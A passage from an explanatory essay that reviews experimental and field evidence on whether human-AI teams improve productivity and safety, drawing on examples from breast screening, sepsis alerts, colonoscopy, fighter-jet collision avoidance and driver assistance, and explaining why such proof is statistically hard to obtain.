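Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, studied a much less specialised group, 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, worked through several sources, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Participants could earn more for better answers, up to about $18 in gift cards.

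People with less education gained 1.24 standard deviations from the assistant, and those with more education gained 0.83, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.55 to 0.14. Chat records suggest that some of the gap remained because the more educated participants used the assistant somewhat more effectively, for example by writing more detailed requests.

Everyone then answered questions about the same problem, including its cause, without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. They had evidently taken in something about the problem while using the AI. Among heavy users, those who also put effort into the task did much better on these questions. But participants chose how hard to work, so other differences between them could explain this.

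Like the Procter & Gamble experiment, this one compared people with AI to people without it, so the large gains are no evidence against the finding that human-AI teams do worse on average than the better of the two alone. Both experiments used models that are now well out of date. Newer models would probably raise people's scores further, but teams would find it harder to outperform those models working alone.

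### When nobody wants to work without AI

Experiments on augmentation need people willing to work without AI, and they are getting harder to find. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran into this problem while studying experienced open-source programmers. Its first trial, in early 2025, randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. According to the trial's abstract, as quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

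METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes these figures probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Other programmers declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

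The early slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools, but the later trial can't reliably replace it. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or going back to fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Fixed tasks would also make it easier to test the AI alone.

### Skill and rare failures

The Procter & Gamble experiment lasted a day, and participants in Argentina finished in about 21 minutes, so neither experiment could show how a year of working with AI affects people's skills. Cruces and colleagues cite three studies in which people who relied on AI instead of working through problems did worse when they later had to manage without it. More encouragingly, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. But answering customers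 faster is only part of the job, and Bainbridge's warning was about skills that people rarely use.

Experiments also provide little evidence about rare failures. Many measure only overall accuracy, which does not measure how much harm the errors do, as with the brake parts. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest weighting errors by the harm they do.

Even with such weights, a small test may contain no serious failures to count. Some experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used as many as 500 different images, and others as few as 15. If a dangerous kind of case turns up once in 1,000 images, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none, and a sample of 15 has a 98.5% chance. Researchers can deliberately add dangerous cases they know about, but unforeseen ones are more likely to be discovered in hospitals and on roads.

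## Has safety or reliability improved where such teams are used?

Evidence about rare failures has to come mostly from teams in actual use, and it is easy to misread. Suppose a hospital buys software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A nurse checks every warning on a screen designed using a published framework. A year later, fewer patients are dying. The hospital could credit the software, the nurse's checks or the framework, but it would need a separate comparison to test each claim.

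| Claim | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The system improved outcomes | Similar patients treated with and without the software |
| The teaming arrangement improved outcomes | The same software with the work divided differently, such as with and without the nurse's check |
| Following the framework improved outcomes | Systems that teams designed with the framework and systems that they designed without it |

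The fall in deaths alone does not establish any of these claims, since the hospital may also have hired more doctors or had a mild winter. Most studies of real use test the first claim, and only a few provide much evidence for or against the second.

### Direct tests of a framework

The third claim has the least support. No published trial appears to have compared accidents, injuries or deaths between systems designed with and without a named framework. The closest evidence comes from experiments with the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), which a US government and industry group developed in 2019. MAST adapts nine standards that American intelligence agencies use to judge analysts' reports, such as identifying sources and explaining uncertainty. In the experiments, users gave a system 1 to 4 points on each standard, for a total of 9 to 36.

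Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) tested two systems in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*. One helped airport security officers decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The other, READIT, grouped and summarised news reports for intelligence analysts looking for a terrorist plot. The researchers designed one version of each system to score high on MAST and another to score low. The high-scoring face matcher showed its confidence level and where its training pictures came from, while the low-scoring one gave only its answer. The researchers randomly assigned 146 working security officers and 23 government analysts to one version or the other.

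| Average result | High-scoring version | Low-scoring version | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' MAST score | 26.5 | 21.0 | < 0.001 |
| Officers' trust, out of 7 | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.023 |
| Officers' accuracy | 77% | 75% | 0.097 |
| Officers' time per decision | 13.3 s | 11.3 s | 0.010 |
| Analysts' MAST score | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.002 |
| Analysts' trust, out of 7 | 5.11 | 4.42 | 0.119 |
| Analysts' report score, out of 5 | 2.82 | 3.33 | 0.505 |

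Officers trusted the high-scoring version more, although the difference between their groups on a second trust questionnaire was not significant. They also took longer over each decision with the high-scoring version, but were not significantly more accurate. The analysts wrote slightly worse reports with it, though the groups were so small that this could easily be chance. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the analysts' data are compatible with anything from a loss of two points on the five-point scale to a gain of one. The officers' data are compatible with no gain in accuracy or with a gain of four or five percentage points.

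It is also unclear whether the extra trust was beneficial. The face-matching algorithm was right 95% of the time in its original tests but only about 56% of the time on the pictures the researchers added to challenge the officers, so trusting it more on those pictures was probably a mistake. Salehi and colleagues did not measure whether trust matched the system's performance, and they say the link between MAST and appropriate trust is still an open question.

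The experiments also can't show what a framework adds to ordinary good design. *PADTHAI-MM* explains how largely the same researchers turned MAST into a design method. Designers set target scores, sketch features that should reach them, ask users to rate a mock-up, build a prototype, and go back a step if the scores fall short. The researchers built both versions of READIT this way and deliberately left features out of the low-scoring one. They therefore compared a version that gave more information with one that gave less. The useful comparison would be with what a competent team would have built without MAST. Users also read a description of the relevant features beside each question as they scored, which probably helped the version with more features.

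An earlier version of READIT shows that a design can score well and still be impractical. It was meant to summarise social media posts, and 43 people recruited online rated a video walk-through of it. The high-scoring version did significantly better on eight of the nine criteria, and its viewers trusted it more. The team dropped the design because they had no suitable data and the project's advisers doubted that it could become a credible prototype for real analysts. Through the method's repeated consultation, the team found the problem before anyone built the system.

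To test a framework properly, researchers could give the same brief to 20 development teams, randomly assign half to use the framework, and count the errors people make with each product. Testing thousands of users on just two products would not be enough, because one of the two development teams might have better programmers.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The evidence for the first claim is much better, and the strongest example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in European screening. In the other group, an AI system first rated each mammogram's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas for them.

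Earlier analyses, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion*, found that the new arrangement cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Because a programme can find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts behind them.

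| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to count the new arrangement as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that test.

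Press coverage went further, with ecancer reporting that AI reduces interval cancers by 12% and a Barcelona radiologist, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), calling the result a clinically relevant improvement. The trial did not establish a reduction, since its data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women.

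The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. The AI group had 76 more of them but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in total in groups of almost equal size. Some of the 65 may be cancers that two radiologists would have found at the next screening, so the women were diagnosed earlier. Others may be overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused any trouble and were treated unnecessarily. The next round of screening should help to distinguish the two, because cancers found early will be missing from the AI group's next results. None of the trial's analyses was designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

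The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. These limits matter because AI may be much less accurate in some clinics than in others. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, pooled results for AI working alone. It used the AUC, which is the chance that the AI rates a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. The pooled AUC was about 0.89, but the plausible range for a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96.

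The MASAI trial is good evidence that the whole package of risk sorting, image marks and single reading improved screening in Sweden, at least by finding more cancers with far less reading. It can't show which part helped, because all three were introduced together. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it doesn't test complementarity.

### Does the arrangement matter?

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested replacing the second radiologist with an AI, using past mammograms from 50,000 women at two British screening centres. Twenty-two human readers judged the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. Overall, the arrangement was no worse than two human readers, within a margin of 5%, and needed less human work.

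The arbitrators improved the results by dismissing many of the AI's false alarms, which spared healthy women a recall. But they also overruled the AI on some women whose cancers were found later, between screenings or at the next one, which delayed those women's diagnoses. A screening programme can't use the AI's accuracy alone to predict how many cancers it will find, because the number also depends on who makes the final decision and how well they judge.

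People sometimes get almost none of the benefit a machine could offer. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a randomised experiment in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, with no patients at risk. Doctors with access to the now outdated GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The confidence interval for the doctors' gain ran from −4 to 8 points, so a modest benefit is possible. A hospital that had tested only the model would have expected a much larger gain from buying it.

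### Sepsis warnings at Johns Hopkins

TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, is often cited as a success for human-machine teaming. It monitors patients' records and raises an alert when it detects signs of sepsis. A clinician then examines the patient, confirms or dismisses the alert, and orders any treatment.

Roy Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 on two years of use of sepsis-alert software at five hospitals, where it monitored about 590,000 patients. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis for whom the software had raised an alert before anyone gave antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

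No one randomly assigned clinicians to respond quickly, so the figure is hard to interpret. Suppose the alerts had no effect, but some patients had obvious symptoms and others had puzzling ones. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Patients | Die | Alert confirmed promptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious symptoms | 100 | 10% | 80% |
| Puzzling symptoms | 100 | 20% | 30% |

Clinicians would promptly confirm 110 alerts, and 14 of those patients (12.7%) would die. Of the other 90 patients, 16 (17.8%) would die. Prompt confirmation would seem to save five lives in every hundred when it had saved none. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, which should remove part of this bias, but hospital records don't fully capture how hard a patient is to diagnose. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians responded fastest to the patients closest to death.

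A more basic problem is that every patient in the comparison had an alert. The study therefore concerns the benefit of responding quickly to TREWS, but a hospital deciding whether to install the system needs to know how its patients would do without any alerts. Suchi Saria, one of the project's leaders, had also founded a company to sell the system.

In a companion study, Katharine Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians who used TREWS. They tended to describe it as a partner that supported their judgement rather than replacing it. Most did not understand how the software worked, but had come to trust it because of their experience with it, because experts endorsed it and because it left the decisions to them. This fits Lee and See's account of what trust is based on, and may explain why clinicians did not ignore the alerts. But interviews can't establish that leaving the decision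 to clinicians saved lives. Nobody compared TREWS with a version that, for instance, ordered the antibiotics itself unless a clinician objected.

The results also provide little evidence about other sepsis software. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an independent check of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed before anyone outside the company evaluated it. Across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians using it had little chance of discovering this, because they saw alerts one patient at a time and got no alert for the patients it missed.

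Four American stroke centres used a stronger design, which hospitals could copy for sepsis. At different, randomly chosen times, the centres introduced software that detected blocked arteries on brain scans and messaged the whole treatment team, so researchers could compare centres that had the software with centres still waiting for it. Among 243 treated patients, doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner with the software. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better, and it can't separate the benefit of the detection from that of the group messages.

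### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

In hospitals, a person usually makes the final decision, but the US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. The Air Force began using it on F-16 fighters in 2014. Until then, flying a working aircraft into the ground had accounted for about a quarter of the Air Force's F-16 losses and most of its F-16 pilot deaths.

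The system continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it started an emergency recovery now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It waits until almost the last moment when a recovery would still work. It then rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and returns control to the pilot, who can override it throughout. Its designers ranked its goals in an unusual order: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and then prevent collisions. Pilots would soon have switched off a system that kept taking control during low flying.

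In a cockpit recording that the Air Force released in 2016, a student pilot faints during a hard turn and the aircraft dives at supersonic speed. His instructor shouts at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's automatic recovery system pulls it out of the dive as the student regains consciousness. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving roughly a dozen pilots.

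This evidence is stronger than its lack of a control group might suggest, because investigators can reconstruct each incident from the flight recorder, and an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly crash without intervention. The incidents also support letting the system act on its own, since a warning alone would not have helped the student, who had fainted. Frameworks that reserve every life-and-death decision for a person would need an exception for when that person is unconscious.

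A count of saves is still an incomplete measure of safety. In some incidents the pilot was conscious and might have recovered unaided a second later. Pilots may also take more risks because they know they have the system, and the count would not include any resulting accidents. The Air Force and the manufacturer both have an interest in a high count. Comparing crashes per flying hour before and after 2014 would account for these possibilities, but such crashes are so rare that one or two more or fewer could change the result.

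### Partial driving automation

Cars provide far more data. Partial driving automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Many drivers assume that it makes them safer. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of whether this was true for Nissan and BMW cars. American insurers fund both organisations and would benefit from anything that reduced claims.

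The researchers used insurance claims and police-reported crashes to compare cars with partial automation to similar cars without it. Many of the cars also had crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking, so the researchers had to separate their effects from those of partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what the crash-avoidance features already did. David Harkey, the Insurance Institute's president, compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats, which are convenient but don't make anyone safer.

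The data show whether a car had the system, but usually not whether the driver had switched it on before a crash. Suppose a fifth of crashes happen on roads where drivers can use the system, and drivers use it half the time there. If it prevented 30% of crashes while it was on, total crashes would fall by only 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3%. Differences in who buys the better-equipped cars could easily hide an effect of that size. The studies therefore give buyers no reason to expect fewer crashes, but they don't prove that the system has no effect while it is on.

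Automatic emergency braking uses sensors similar to those in partial automation, but the driver does all the driving and the car intervenes only if she fails to brake. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute found in 2017 that cars with such braking and a collision warning hit the car ahead about half as often as similar cars without them. With partial automation, the car does most of the steering and speed control, and the driver has to watch for its mistakes, a task Bainbridge warned that people do badly.

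In the fighter aircraft, as with emergency braking, the person operates the vehicle and the machine intervenes when the person occasionally lapses. This suggests that machines may be better backups for people than people are for machines. That conclusion is tentative, because no one has compared the two arrangements using the same sensors and drivers, and a braking system has a much simpler job than one that steers.

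### Colonoscopy without the AI

Working with a machine can improve results but leave people worse at the job when the machine is off. During colonoscopies, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Researchers judge the doctors by the share of patients in whom they find at least one. *Augmentation or erosion* cites two randomised trials in which AI that marked possible growths on the screen raised this share, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people got cancer.

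Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. They compared those done after the centres had introduced AI into routine use with those from the three months before.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Number | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

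The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's marks become less attentive or less skilled without them.

The result could have other explanations, because the study compared centres before and after they got the AI, with no control group of centres that never got it. The patients in the second period may have been healthier or different in other ways, and the two periods fell at different times of year. The doctors were also busier in the second period. Their total rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382 (648 without AI and 734 with it), and tired or hurried doctors may find less.

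The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies done with AI, which is more than they found without AI in the same months but less than they had found before the AI was introduced. That figure is surprisingly low if AI helps as much as the trials suggest. The later patients may just have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors' own searching may have deteriorated so much that the AI could not make up for it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

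Even if the whole loss is real, hospitals may still have reason to keep the AI. Suppose it raises detection by 9 to 14 percentage points when it is on, as in the two trials, and lowers it by six when it is off. Doctors would then still find adenomas in more patients overall if they used it in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. But they would be more likely to miss adenomas in patients examined while the system was down. A better study would randomly assign some centres to get the AI a year later than others, and regularly test doctors in both groups without it.

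### Why proof is scarce

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose an airport wants to show that a new arrangement of scanner and screener halves the share of weapons that get through, from 2% to 1%. The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, 1.96 sets the usual 5% standard for significance, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 0.02 and 0.01, this comes to about 2,300.

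That is 2,300 *weapons* for each arrangement. If one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon, the airport has to screen 2.3 million bags under each arrangement, and someone has to identify the weapons that both the scanner and the screener missed. Breast screening has the same problem. At about seven cancers per 1,000 women, 2,300 cancers would require roughly 330,000 women in each group. MASAI could detect a difference in the share of cancers found with only about 400 cancers per group because ordinary screening missed about a quarter of them, but a team that already misses fewer would need more cases to show an improvement.

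A system with no recorded failures may still be less reliable than its record suggests. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n*. An AI agent that has handed over control 300 times without a problem could therefore fail as often as once in every 100 handovers. At that rate, an office with 100 handovers a day would average one failure a day.

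Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. Few products stay the same for that long, and developers kept working on screening software during the trial. If a company updates its system every few months, researchers must either treat different versions as one product or start counting again after each update.

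Results from studies of different teams are also hard to combine. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, reviewed the measures in use and found no agreed set, which they attributed mainly to the variety of applications. A drone study might report how often the operator intervenes, while a hospital study might report how soon patients get antibiotics, and these results can't be pooled. Evidence about design frameworks would be even harder to pool, because accident reports rarely record whether the designers followed one.

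Researchers can get answers sooner by counting something more common than the harm, such as adenomas instead of cancers, or near misses instead of crashes. But the substitute measure could improve without any reduction in harm, for example if the extra adenomas detected would never have become cancer. Organisations can also introduce a system in stages, in random order, as the stroke centres did. This takes little extra effort if they can't equip every site at once anyway, but they have to plan it before the first site starts using the system.
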